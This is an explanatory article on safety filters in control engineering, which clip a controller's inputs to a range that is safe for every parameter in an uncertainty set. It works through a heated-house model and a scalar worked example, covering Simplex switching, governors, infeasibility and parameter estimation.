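# Safety filters that clip control inputs to a range safe under every parameter in an uncertainty set

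## What a safety filter does

A safety filter is a layer between a controller and the machine or process it drives. The filter checks each command against a constraint and either passes it on or replaces it with one that satisfies the constraint. Engineers use these filters when a controller performs well but nobody can prove that it will be safe in every situation. The controller may be a neural network, a complicated optimiser or a human.

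*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a human in that role. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

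That system had one recovery manoeuvre and used it only when a crash was close. Other filters make smaller corrections, and some of these work even when the system's physical constants are uncertain. Such a filter computes which inputs would be safe for every plausible value of the constants, then replaces the proposed input with the nearest safe one.

### A heated room

The quantity to keep in bounds is the room's temperature, which control engineers call the state and write x(t), where t counts time steps of, say, an hour. The quantity to choose is the heating power over the coming hour, the input u(t). A simple model connects them:

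x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

The number a is the share of the present temperature that carries over to the next hour, and it is closer to 1 in a heavy, well-insulated building. The number b is how many degrees one kilowatt of heating adds by the end of the hour. Both are parameters, meaning fixed properties of the building and its heater. The last term, w(t), changes every hour and covers everything else that affects the temperature, such as cold coming through the walls, sunshine, people, or a running oven.

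Pergantis, Priyadarshan and colleagues (2024), in *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house*, fitted a model of this form to a 1920s house in Indiana, using 30 days of hourly data. They treated the house as a store of heat with capacity C that leaks through a thermal resistance R. Solving this model over a time step Δt gives a = exp(−Δt/RC) and b = (1 − a)R. Their fit gave a = 0.8 and R = 0.7 °C per kilowatt, so b is 0.14 °C per kilowatt. With a = 0.8, the house's temperature moves a fifth of the way each hour toward the value where it would eventually settle.

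Much of w(t) is predictable, since weather forecasts exist and people keep habits. With those predictions included, the model's typical error one hour ahead was 0.41 °C on data that Pergantis and colleagues had kept out of the fitting. The unpredictable remainder is the disturbance in the strict sense, a new and unforeseen addition to the state at each step. (The 0.41 °C is not a clean measure of it, because errors in a and b contribute too.)

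Representing the state with one number is a drastic simplification. According to *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning* (2019), controllers designed from such a model reach the desired temperature but typically underperform. One reason is that many heating systems adjust their water temperature to the weather, so the same valve opening delivers a different amount of heat on different days. This makes a range for b easier to defend than a single value.

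The occupants of the Indiana house asked for 20 °C by day, and the constraint required the controller to plan for temperatures within 3 °C of that, between 17 and 23 °C.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose it is −10 °C outside and 18 °C inside, and people and appliances give off 1 kW. Assume for now that the fitted numbers are exact and there is no disturbance. The loop then runs as follows.

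1. A thermometer measures the state, 18 °C.
2. The nominal controller, the one whose job is to heat the house well and cheaply, proposes an input. Electricity is expensive this hour, so it proposes no heating at all.
3. The safety filter puts the measured state and the proposed input into the model. The prediction for the next hour is 16.6 °C, which is too cold.
4. The filter replaces the proposal with the nearest input that meets the constraint. Each kilowatt adds 0.14 °C, so this is about 3.1 kW.
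5. The heater runs at 3.1 kW, and an hour later the loop starts again.

Had the nominal controller proposed 10 kW, the prediction would have been 18 °C and the filter would have passed the proposal unchanged.

Hobbs and colleagues define the filter as a function of the state and the proposed input. Its first aim is to keep the system within its constraints, and its second is to apply an input as close to the proposed one as those constraints allow. Surveys often divide the filter into parts. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) lists a monitor that checks the proposed input, a fallback policy known to keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposed input when the monitor flags it. In the room, calculating the range of safe heating powers performs most of these functions, since the range both identifies an unsafe proposal and supplies its replacement.

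An engineer can build the safety check into the controller that performs the task. Pergantis and colleagues' controller plans 24 hours ahead and treats the temperature band as one constraint in the same optimisation that weighs energy cost, peak demand and comfort. This works well as long as the controller is an optimiser with an explicit list of constraints. A neural network has no such list, and it is hard to prove how it will behave in every state.

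The separate filter avoids that proof. Its check uses only a, b, w, the present temperature and the proposed input, not the rule that produced that input. A learning controller can therefore change its rule every hour without anyone having to change the filter. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more complex controller does not make the filter harder to verify, and that engineers need not verify it again each time the controller changes. One of their examples is the Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders upload code to drive a group of small robots. Its operators do not verify the code but filter its commands so that the robots cannot collide.

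A safety filter is another component that can fail and must be certified, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller would meet the requirements. They also want some confidence in the nominal controller before a filter is added. A controller designed without accounting for its filter can repeatedly push against the limit, making the inputs oscillate and performance suffer. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) describe this as chattering in *Safety Filtering While Training*.

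### Switch, change the target, or change the input

Instead of moving an unsafe input to the nearest safe value, a filter can switch to a backup controller already known to be safe. This blunter approach is the principle of the Simplex architecture, which came out of work on industrial computing in the 1990s. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, used it to introduce new control software while a system was running, and demonstrated it on a process from semiconductor manufacturing. The F-16's system belongs to the same family. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the design from control to the perception software of autonomous vehicles and machines.

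Switching lets engineers verify a single backup manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognise it when it happens. But it can change the input abruptly. In the room, a switch might take the heater from zero to whatever power an old thermostat sets, when 3.1 kW would have been enough. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) attribute the jittery motion of some filtered systems to this sudden change. Backup controllers make it worse because they tend to push the input to its extremes.

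A reference governor intervenes before the controller computes its output. It changes the reference, the target that the controller tries to reach, and leaves the controller's output alone. If the occupants set a thermostat to a value that would make the room overshoot its limit, the governor lowers that value before it reaches the thermostat. Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2016), in *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints*, survey a large literature on such schemes and describe them as additions to systems that a controller has already stabilised. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) describes the usual test for a candidate target, which is to predict how the system and controller would respond together if the target were held constant, and check whether the constraints hold over the whole prediction.

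Learning can invalidate a prediction about the controller and the system together. For example, a thermostat might heat in proportion to the gap between the target r and the temperature x, so that u = k(r − x). Substituting this into the room model gives a next temperature of (a − bk)x + bkr + w, which depends on the controller's setting k. If learning changes k, the old prediction is wrong and any guarantee based on it no longer holds.

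The action governor is also an add-on supervisor, but it sits after the controller and adjusts the control input itself. Li, Han and colleagues (2020) introduced it under that name in *Action Governor for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Non-Convex Constraints*, building on two earlier schemes that also corrected a controller's output. At each step, the governor solves a small optimisation problem to find the input closest to the controller's proposal among those that the actuator can deliver and that lead to a safe next state. The system being controlled must be linear and unchanging, but the controller may be nonlinear, vary over time or learn. According to Li and colleagues, an action governor also has more safe options than a reference governor, because it can correct each step differently instead of having to find one constant target that works for the whole prediction.

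The first version of the action governor assumed an exactly known linear model. Later work extended it to uncertain models and combined it with reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) then stated the theory for general systems with bounded uncertainty. Its governor looks for the safe input closest to the proposed one and, borrowing from Simplex, hands over to a backup controller if no safe input exists. The backup controller stays fixed because engineers use it beforehand to compute which states are safe, while the separate learning controller can change freely.

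Hobbs and colleagues use "run time assurance" to cover both switching and gradual correction. They note that people in many fields have invented the idea independently, under names such as sandboxing, active safety and conflict resolution. They exclude reference governors from the definition because these act on the controller's input, not its output.

### Unknown parameters and the meaning of "safe"

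The example so far took a = 0.8 and b = 0.14 as exact, which a month of data from one house does not justify. It is more accurate to say that the true parameters lie somewhere in a bounded set, called the uncertainty set. An input is admissible if it satisfies the constraint for every parameter value in that set.

Suppose the engineer trusts a = 0.8 but knows only that b lies between 0.10 and 0.18 °C per kilowatt. To stay at 17 °C, the room still needs to be 0.43 °C warmer than it would be without heating. If b is 0.10, this takes 4.3 kW, so that is now the smallest admissible input. Similarly, the largest admissible input depends on the highest possible b, 0.18. If the nominal controller proposes 3.5 kW, the filter raises it to 4.3 kW. But if b is actually 0.14, the filter has rejected a safe input, because 3.5 kW would have left the room at just over 17 °C.

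A filter's rejection of inputs that are actually safe is called conservatism, and it grows with the uncertainty set. Conservatism wastes some electricity in a house, but in an aircraft it can lead pilots to stop using the filter. One pilot told researchers studying the F-16's system that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

Unknown parameters and disturbances both make the next state uncertain, and some papers merge them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, for instance, put every mismatch between model and reality into one bounded term added to the predicted state. This is convenient, but it ignores a difference in what can be learned from measurements. They can narrow the range for a and b because the walls of the house will be the same tomorrow, but today's disturbance may not help predict tomorrow's.

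The disturbance must also be bounded for the filter to guarantee safety with certainty. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (2019) models the heat from occupants, sunlight and appliances in a single room as normally distributed, which makes arbitrarily large values rare but possible. The result is therefore a probability of 0.98 that the room stays between 23 and 28 °C for 50 minutes.

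"Safe" here means only that a stated constraint holds at every step, provided that the true parameters lie in the uncertainty set, the disturbance stays within its bound and the measured state is correct. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the real system departs significantly from the model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds practical conditions, including fresh estimates of the state and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. A filter must also keep the system out of states that meet the constraint now but make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour has not yet hit it but can no longer stop in time.

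The definition also leaves the choice of constraint to the designer. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026) trained a heating controller in a simulation of a real apartment in Switzerland and put a filter on its valve. When the power grid operator asked for lower consumption, the apartment had to stay within a set energy budget until the request ended. A penalty in the controller's reward encouraged this but could not guarantee it, so they added the filter. With the filter, consumption stayed within the budget during every request. The temperature left the comfortable range slightly more often than under the learned controller alone, because the filter did not constrain temperature.

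## The largest and smallest admissible inputs of a scalar system

In the heated room example, one parameter was uncertain and only the lower temperature limit was close. A filter usually must handle two uncertain parameters, two limits and inputs of either sign. If the system is scalar, meaning its state and input are single numbers, the admissible inputs still form one interval, and two short formulas give its ends.

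The present state is x and the input is u. The true a lies between a_lo and a_hi, and the true b lies between b_lo and b_hi, with b_lo greater than zero. The calculation is the same whether these ranges come from physics or from data.

### Limits on the expected state and on the actual state

The next state is a x + b u + w, and nobody knows w when the filter has to act. The filter therefore constrains the rest of the expression:

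D_L ≤ a x + b u ≤ D_U, for every a and b in their ranges

If the disturbance w averages zero, a x + b u is the expected next state. When part of w is predictable, like the weather in the room example, the engineer can subtract the prediction from both limits and treat only the remainder as disturbance.

In the room example, the limits that matter are on the actual temperature rather than the expected one. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) shows how to convert limits on the actual state into limits on the expected state, for a controller that must learn a and b while keeping a scalar system in a safe region. If the disturbance never exceeds some amount in either direction, keeping the actual state within its limits is the same as keeping the expected state within limits that are tighter by that amount at each end.

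If the disturbance in the room never exceeds 0.5 °C, for example, the expected temperature has to stay between 17.5 and 22.5 °C. The room then has to warm by 0.93 °C instead of 0.43 °C, so the smallest admissible heating power rises from 4.3 to 9.3 kW.

If the disturbance is normally distributed, no such bound exists, so Schiffer and Janson allow a small probability δ of any violation during a run of T steps. Each step can fail in two ways, too high or too low, which makes 2T possible failures. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. Limiting each failure to a probability of δ/(2T) therefore keeps the total probability within δ.

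To do this, the engineer uses quantiles of the disturbance. Let F⁻¹(p) be the value that w stays below with probability p, and let X_L and X_U be the limits on the actual state. The limits on the expected state are then

D_L = X_L − F⁻¹(δ/2T)

D_U = X_U − F⁻¹(1 − δ/2T)

The first quantile is negative for any reasonable δ, so subtracting it raises the lower limit. For a normal disturbance with standard deviation σ and δ = 5%, each limit tightens by 1.96σ for a single step, 3.48σ for 100 steps, 4.06σ for 1,000 and 4.56σ for 10,000. The tightening keeps growing, though slowly, so the two limits would meet in a long enough run. Schiffer and Janson avoid this by applying their safety requirement to the expected state, whose limits can stay fixed for a run of any length.

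The disturbance can push the actual state outside the limits D_L and D_U. For example, if the limits are ±2, an expected state of 1.8 and a disturbance of 1.2 put the system at 3. The filter must then choose an input that brings the next expected state back within the limits.

### Deriving the two bounds

The expected state must not exceed the upper limit D_U for any a and b in their ranges, so the filter only has to check the largest value of a x + b u. Since a and b vary independently, this is the largest a x plus the largest b u.

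The input has no effect on a x. The largest value of this term is a_hi x if x is positive and a_lo x if x is negative. Subtracting it from the limit leaves a margin for the input:

m_U = D_U − max(a x)

The input must satisfy b u ≤ m_U for every b in its range. The worst-case b depends on the sign of u. A positive input pushes the state up toward the limit, and pushes hardest when b is largest, so the worst case is b_hi. A negative input pulls the state away from the limit, and the danger is that it pulls too weakly, so the worst case is b_lo.

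If m_U is zero or more, the state would respect the upper limit without any input, and there is room for a positive one. If m_U is negative, the state might exceed the limit on its own. The input then has to be negative enough to make up the shortfall even if b is as small as possible. This gives the largest admissible input:

u_max = m_U / b_hi if m_U ≥ 0

u_max = m_U / b_lo if m_U < 0

The lower limit works the same way with the roles reversed. Its margin is m_L = D_L − min(a x), and the input must satisfy b u ≥ m_L for every b. If m_L is positive, the state needs a push upward, and the worst case is that the push is weak. If m_L is negative, a downward input is allowed, and the worst case is that it is strong. So

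u_min = m_L / b_lo if m_L ≥ 0

u_min = m_L / b_hi if m_L < 0

A program does not need the case distinction, because u_max is always the smaller of m_U/b_lo and m_U/b_hi, and u_min is always the larger of m_L/b_lo and m_L/b_hi. In the room example, u was never negative because the heater could only warm, so the smallest power depended on the lowest b and the largest power on the highest b.

Schiffer and Janson (2025), in a sequel with the same main title, define these bounds inside their algorithm without writing out the solution. Their upper bound is the largest u for which the maximum of a x + b u over the uncertainty set is at most D_U. Their lower bound is the smallest u for which the minimum of a x + b u over the set is at least D_L. The uncertainty set is a square around the current estimates, containing every pair (a, b) in which neither number is more than some ε from its estimate.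 (The table of notation in the 2024 paper has a misprint here, with a maximum where the second definition needs a minimum.)

The rule for choosing b is a special case of a method for inequalities with uncertain coefficients. Hladík and Ratschan (2013), in *Efficient Solution of a Class of Quantified Constraints with Quantifier Prefix Exists-Forall*, describe it and credit it to Rohn and Kreslová. The method writes each unknown as the difference of two nonnegative numbers, say u = p − n. It then pairs p with the upper end of the coefficient's range and n with the lower end. The requirement that b u ≤ m_U for every b becomes

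b_hi p − b_lo n ≤ m_U

so one ordinary inequality replaces infinitely many.

These bounds assume that a and b vary independently. In the Indiana house, b = (1 − a)R, so for a given R, b falls as a rises. A rectangle of ranges then includes combinations of a and b that cannot occur. The bounds are still safe, but they can reject inputs that would be allowed by a set that fits the possible combinations more closely.

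### Clipping gives the nearest admissible input

Each pair (a, b) on its own allows the inputs from (D_L − a x)/b to (D_U − a x)/b. The admissible inputs are the ones that all these intervals share. An overlap of intervals is either an interval or empty, so if u_min ≤ u_max, every input between them is admissible. The filter then applies

u = max(min(u_nom, u_max), u_min)

where u_nom is the nominal controller's proposal.

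The formula returns the admissible input nearest to u_nom. If u_nom lies within the interval, the formula returns it unchanged, and no input can be closer. If u_nom lies above u_max, the formula returns u_max, and every other admissible input is smaller and so further from u_nom. The same argument applies when u_nom lies below u_min.

Fikri (2026), in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, proves a version of this for a single motor subject to several safety constraints and torque limits. Each constraint bounds the input from one side, and the sign of the input's coefficient determines which side. The admissible range then runs from the highest lower bound to the lowest upper bound. The filter measures the size of a correction with a weight taken from the nominal controller's cost function, but with a single input the weight makes no difference because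 it scales every distance equally.

Clipping also avoids the abrupt changes that come with switching to a backup controller. It never increases the difference between two proposed inputs. The bounds also vary continuously with the state, since both cases of each formula equal zero where they meet.

### A worked example

Suppose a lies between 0.9 and 1.3, b lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the limits on the expected state are ±2. The system is at x = 3, and the nominal controller outputs −0.6x, which is −1.8 here.

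For the upper bound, the largest a x is 1.3 × 3 = 3.9, so m_U = 2 − 3.9 = −1.9. Because m_U is negative, the filter divides by the smallest b and gets u_max = −1.9/0.8 = −2.375.

For the lower bound, the smallest value of a x is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so m_L = −2 − 2.7 = −4.7. Because m_L is also negative, the filter divides by the highest b and gets u_min = −4.7/1.2 ≈ −3.917.

The admissible interval runs from −3.917 to −2.375. The proposal of −1.8 lies above it, so the filter applies −2.375 instead.

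If a is 1.3 and b is 0.8, the correction was necessary, because −1.8 would have given an expected state of 3.9 − 1.44 = 2.46. With −2.375 the expected state is exactly 2. If the true values are instead in the middle of their ranges, a = 1.1 and b = 1, the filter has overridden a safe input, because −1.8 would have given 3.3 − 1.8 = 1.5. The pairs for which −1.8 is unsafe make up only about 12% of the area of the uncertainty set, but a single unsafe pair is enough to make an input inadmissible.

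Using the wrong end of a parameter's range removes the safety guarantee. Always dividing by b_hi, for example, would give u_max = −1.583 and let the unsafe proposal through. The misprinted definition in the 2024 paper would put the lower bound at −7.375, and an input that low would send a system with a = 0.9 and b = 1.2 to −6.15.

Better knowledge of the parameters makes the filter less conservative. If a lies between 1.05 and 1.15 and b between 0.95 and 1.05, the margin m_U is 2 − 3.45 = −1.45 and u_max is −1.45/0.95 = −1.526, so the proposal of −1.8 now passes unchanged. The table compares the two uncertainty sets with the case where a and b are known exactly. Its last column gives the state above which the filter changes the nominal controller's proposal of −0.6x.

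| Range of a | Range of b | Admissible inputs at x = 3 | Filter intervenes above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.3 | 0.8 to 1.2 | −3.917 to −2.375 | x = 2.44 |
| 1.05 to 1.15 | 0.95 to 1.05 | −4.905 to −1.526 | x = 3.45 |
| exactly 1.1 | exactly 1 | −5.3 to −1.3 | x = 4 |

In the last row, the filter changes the proposed input only when it would be unsafe for the true system. The resulting controller clips a linear input −Kx using the true a and b. Schiffer and Janson call this a truncated linear controller, and they use the best controller of this kind as the benchmark for an algorithm that has to learn the parameters.

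### Why b must have a known sign

The formulas divide by b_lo, so they are undefined if b_lo is zero, which means the input might have no effect. For example, if the room's heater may be broken, b could be anything from 0 to 0.18. When the room is about to become too cold, no power setting is certain to warm it, so no input is admissible. In the worked example, the interval would be empty for every x above D_U/a_hi = 1.54, the point above which the state might exceed the upper limit if the input had no effect.

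The problem is worse if b could be positive or negative, as with a motor that someone may have wired backwards. Any nonzero input then pushes the state up for some b in the range and down for another, so an input that corrects the state under one sign of b does harm under the other. This is true even if the engineer knows the motor's strength exactly. With a = 1.1 and x = 3, the input must be at most −1.3 if b is 1 and at least 1.3 if b is −1, so no input satisfies both.

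The filter can still permit inputs when none is needed. At x = 0, the same motor may receive any input between −2 and 2, and a small test input there could reveal the sign before the system is in danger.

Hladík and Ratschan give an example of the same failure with two unknowns. They look for x₁ and x₂ such that

[−1, 3] x₁ + [−3, 1] x₂ ≤ −2

holds for every choice of coefficients from the two ranges. There is no solution, because both ranges contain zero and the worst case of the left side can never be negative. Narrowing the first range to [2, 3] makes the problem solvable. For example, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 0 give a left side between −3 and −2.

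If the range for b is entirely negative, the engineer can reverse the sign of the input and use the same formulas. Schiffer and Janson therefore assume a positive b only to simplify their proofs, and exclude b = 0 as a degenerate case. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) treats systems with several inputs of uncertain strength, and also assumes known lower bounds strictly above zero. Fikri's guarantees cover uncertainty in the input's effect only if the engineer can represent it as an extra term that has a known bound and enters the system through known channels.

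### When no input is admissible

Even with a positive b_lo, there may be no input that works for every pair (a, b). Assume that a_lo is positive and that zero lies between the limits, as in the worked example, and start with positive x. Up to x = D_U/a_hi, an input of zero is admissible, so the interval cannot be empty. Beyond that point both margins are negative, and the bounds are

u_max = (D_U − a_hi x)/b_lo

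u_min = (D_L − a_lo x)/b_hi

Each bound comes from a different corner of the uncertainty set. The upper one protects a system that drifts away quickly and responds weakly, which needs a strong correction. The lower one protects a system that drifts slowly and responds strongly, which the same correction might throw past the opposite limit. As x grows, u_max falls faster than u_min, and eventually they cross. Setting u_min ≤ u_max and multiplying both sides by b_lo b_hi gives

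b_lo D_L − a_lo b_lo x ≤ b_hi D_U − a_hi b_hi x

and solving for x gives

x ≤ (b_hi D_U − b_lo D_L)/(a_hi b_hi − a_lo b_lo)

In the example, this is (2.4 + 1.6)/(1.56 − 0.72) = 4.76. At that state, −5.24 is the only admissible input. For negative states, the interval is nonempty as long as the distance from zero is at most (b_lo D_U − b_hi D_L)/(a_hi b_hi − a_lo b_lo), which is also 4.76 because the limits are symmetric.

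For symmetric limits ±D the threshold has a simpler form. Let a_c and b_c be the midpoints of the two ranges, and h_a and h_b half their widths. The interval is then nonempty up to

x = D / (h_a + h_b a_c/b_c)

The threshold is inversely proportional to the size of the uncertainty. The narrower ranges in the example are a quarter as wide, so the threshold rises fourfold, to about 19. With exact knowledge there is no threshold, because a large enough input can bring any state back in one step. (A real actuator has a maximum, which adds a limit of its own.)

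The cause is easiest to see in the spread of predictions. For a given x and u, the expected next state can vary by

(a_hi − a_lo)|x| + (b_hi − b_lo)|u|

across the uncertainty set. This spread has to fit between the limits, which are 4 apart in the example. A state far from zero increases the spread directly. It also requires a larger input, which increases the spread again. A bounded disturbance, by contrast, takes the same amount off each limit whatever the state and input are.

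Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, study this problem in continuous time, using a statistical model to learn the error in the engineer's equations. The model's uncertainty depends on the input as well as the state, so the effect of a stronger correction can be harder to predict. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for an admissible input to exist at a given state, and interpret them as a balance between correcting the state and keeping the prediction error small.

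Fikri expresses the test as a margin, u_max − u_min, that a program can monitor. The margin is positive when more than one input is admissible, zero when exactly one is, and negative when none is. In the worked example it is 1.54 at x = 3. Fikri simulated a two-wheeled balancing robot under 16 combinations of extreme modelling errors. The robot remained safe and the margin stayed positive throughout, though it fell as low as 0.007 newton-metres, for a motor with a limit of 1.18.

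### The order of max and min

At x = 5, the example has no admissible input because the upper bound, u_max = −5.625, is below the lower bound, u_min = −5.417. The clipping formula still returns one of these bounds, depending on the order of its two operations.

Schiffer and Janson's version, max(min(u_nom, u_max), u_min), applies the lower bound last, so it returns −5.417 whatever the proposed input u_nom is. This protects the lower limit for every pair in the uncertainty set, but if a is 1.3 and b is 0.8, the expected state is 2.17, which is above the upper limit. The reverse order, min(max(u_nom, u_min), u_max), returns −5.625, also regardless of u_nom. This protects the upper limit for every pair, but if a is 0.9 and b is 1.2, the expected state is −2.25, which is below the lower limit.

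The two orders give the same result when the interval is nonempty, and papers use both. Fikri writes the formula in the second order but applies it only after checking that an admissible input exists. Software may skip this check. The clip function in the Python library NumPy, for example, follows the second order without testing whether the lower bound is below the upper one. If the bounds have crossed, it returns the upper bound for every value and gives no error message. Replacing Schiffer and Janson's formula with this function therefore changes which limit the filter violates when the bounds cross.

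A program should compare the two bounds before it clips. If the lower bound exceeds the upper, the choice of input should depend on which violation would do less harm. For example, if a room must not freeze but can safely be a little too warm, the program should enforce the lower temperature limit. If both violations are equally bad, an input between the two bounds is better than either bound. At x = 5, an input of −5.5 keeps the expected state within ±2.1 for every pair, so the state exceeds neither limit by more than 0.1.

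When the interval is empty, some inputs may still be safe for the true system. If a = 1.1 and b = 1, for example, any input from −7.5 to −3.5 satisfies both limits at x = 5, and both formulas return values in that range. The filter cannot use this fact because it does not have the true values of a and b. Switching to a backup controller does not restore the guarantee for the next step, because the backup controller must also choose an input and no input is safe for every pair in the uncertainty set.

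The remedy is to keep the state below the threshold or to raise the threshold by learning more about the parameters. For a system whose response to the input is uncertain, *Safe Adaptation with Multiplicative Uncertainties Using Robust Safe Set Algorithm* (2019) similarly requires either a small initial range or an adaptation method that shrinks it. Schiffer and Janson's 2024 proof also relies on shrinking the estimated set of parameters. They show that the bounds do not cross if the disturbances stay moderate, the true parameters remain inside the estimated set and that set is small enough. If the run is long enough, all three conditions hold with high probability.

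## Where the uncertainty set comes from

The interval formulas use ranges for a and b as inputs. To get these ranges, the engineer starts with a set that contains the true pair (a, b) and uses data to shrink it.

### The set before any data

Schiffer and Janson point out that if a and b could be any numbers at all, no first input is guaranteed to be safe. At x = 1, for example, whatever input the filter chooses, some value of a is large enough to push the expected state past the limit. (At exactly x = 0, an input of zero is safe for every pair. But the next state is then pure disturbance and carries no information about a or b.)

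These filters assume that the engineer starts with a range for each parameter that contains its true value. The ranges usually come from physics or earlier measurements. For example, *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (Liu, Alan and colleagues, 2025) simulates one car following another, and starts with ranges of 0.1 to 0.6 kg/m for the drag coefficient and 20 to 32 m/s for the speed of the car ahead.

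Schiffer and Janson also assume an initial safe controller, which the learning algorithm uses while it collects its first data. The controller must be able to bring the expected state back within the limits, with a small margin, from any state the disturbance is likely to produce.

If the disturbance is bounded, a small enough box supplies the initial controller. To see why, pick any pair (a, b) from the box and apply the input that would bring the expected state to zero if that pair were correct, u = −(a/b)x. If the true pair is (a*, b*), the expected next state is

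a* x − b* (a/b) x = [(a* − a) − (b* − b)(a/b)] x

Neither difference can exceed the width s of the box (its longer side), and a/b is at most a_hi/b_lo. The expected state is therefore no further from zero than

s (1 + a_hi/b_lo) |x|

Suppose the limits are ±D and the disturbance never exceeds w_max. If the last expected state was within the limits, the present state is at most D + w_max from zero. The controller is then safe at every state it can reach if

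s ≤ D / [(1 + a_hi/b_lo)(D + w_max)]

With limits of ±2, a disturbance of at most 1, a ≤ 1.3 and b ≥ 0.8, this allows a box 2/(2.625 × 3) ≈ 0.25 wide. Schiffer and Janson's own condition first subtracts b_hi/log T from D to leave room for small random test inputs, where T is the number of steps in the run. This term shrinks to zero as T grows, and for 10,000 steps it lowers the permitted width only from 0.254 to 0.237.

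The box in the worked example is 0.4 wide, so it does not meet the condition. Yet the admissible interval is nonempty up to a distance of 4.76 from zero, and no reachable state is further than 3 from zero, which shows that the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary.

It is too strict because it allows for an unlucky choice of pair. With a = 1.3 and b = 0.8, the controller is u = −1.625x. If the true pair is the opposite corner of the box, a = 0.9 and b = 1.2, this controller moves the system from x = 3 to an expected state of −3.15. The midpoint of the box gives u = −1.1x, and the worst expected state from x = 3 is 1.26. When the limits are symmetric, the midpoint controller is safe up to the 4.76 threshold, so its input is admissible wherever any input is. With this midpoint, the box could be 0.63 wide.

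Schiffer and Janson argue that their assumptions are only slightly stronger than assuming the engineer knows a safe controller. They add that an initial safe controller can replace the requirement that the ranges for a and b exclude zero, because the algorithm could first run that controller for (log T)¹⁰ steps to estimate the parameters. This works only for enormous T, since a run of 10,000 steps would need a preliminary phase of over four billion steps.

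### Least squares and its confidence radius

The standard estimate of a and b is the pair that best predicts the states seen so far. Regularised least squares finds the pair that minimises

Σ (x(t+1) − a x(t) − b u(t))² + λ(a² + b²)

where the small positive number λ keeps the answer unique when data are scarce. The solution depends on five sums over the past data:

S_xx = λ + Σ x(t)²

S_uu = λ + Σ u(t)²

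S_xu = Σ x(t) u(t)

S_xy = Σ x(t) x(t+1)

S_uy = Σ u(t) x(t+1)

With Δ = S_xx S_uu − S_xu², the estimates are

â = (S_uu S_xy − S_xu S_uy)/Δ

b̂ = (S_xx S_uy − S_xu S_xy)/Δ

A filter also needs to know how wrong these can be. Schiffer and Janson use a radius ε that, with high probability, neither error exceeds:

ε = B √(max(S_xx, S_uu)/Δ)

For λ = 1, the factor B is α√(log Δ + 4 log T) + a_hi² + b_hi². Here α describes the spread of the disturbance. It is the standard deviation if the disturbance is normal, and at most w_max if the disturbance is bounded. The algorithm recomputes its square uncertainty set from â, b̂ and ε each time the amount of data doubles.

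The radius is small when Δ is large, which requires inputs that are not a fixed multiple of the state. Under u = −0.6x, for example, the next state is (a − 0.6b)x + w. The data then determine a − 0.6b but not a and b separately, so ε never shrinks, however long the run. Random test inputs solve this. For its first T^(2/3) steps, Schiffer and Janson's simpler algorithm adds either 1/log T or −1/log T, with equal probability, to the initial controller's input, and ε is then of order T^(−1/3). The filter's clipping also helps, because the input is then no longer a fixed multiple of the state.

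These rates describe very long runs. In a run of 10,000 steps, the first phase lasts 464 steps and the test inputs are ±0.11. Suppose the true values are a = 1.1 and b = 1, the disturbance is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and the midpoint controller supplies the initial inputs. The formula gives a radius of about 3.9, but the prior box already puts both parameters within 0.2 of its midpoint. Larger test inputs of ±0.6, which are still safe at every reachable state, reduce the radius to about 1.0. The estimates would typically be off by only about 0.05. The radius is much larger because it has to hold with near certainty and comes from a general inequality with loose constants.

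A filter can keep its uncertainty set from becoming larger than the prior box by using only the pairs that lie in both the square and the box. This overlap contains the true pair whenever the square does.

### Discarding parameters that contradict the data

If the disturbance has a known bound, each measurement rules out some pairs with certainty. A pair (a, b) can be the true one only if the disturbance it implies is small enough at every step:

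|x(t+1) − a x(t) − b u(t)| ≤ w_max

Set-membership identification keeps the pairs that pass this test for all the data so far.

For one update, start with the box from the worked example, a between 0.9 and 1.3 and b between 0.8 and 1.2. At x = 3 the filter applied −2.375. Suppose the next state is 0.125, which happens if a = 1.1, b = 1 and the disturbance is −0.8. With w_max = 1, every remaining pair must satisfy

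−0.875 ≤ 3a − 2.375b ≤ 1.125

Within the box, 3a − 2.375b runs from −0.15 to 2, so only the upper limit excludes any pairs. It cuts off a triangle, a third of the box's area, at the corner where a is high and b is low. This triangle contains the pairs that restricted the input most. If the system returns to x = 3, the largest admissible input is now −1.63 instead of −2.375, so the filter leaves the nominal controller's input of −1.8 unchanged.

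The gain depends on keeping the exact shape. The remaining region still contains points with a = 1.3 and others with b = 0.8, so the smallest box around it is the original box, and a filter that stores only the two ranges can't narrow either one from this measurement. However, each measurement can add an edge to the exact shape. Liu and colleagues mention a fixed-size box as a way to stop the number of edges from growing.

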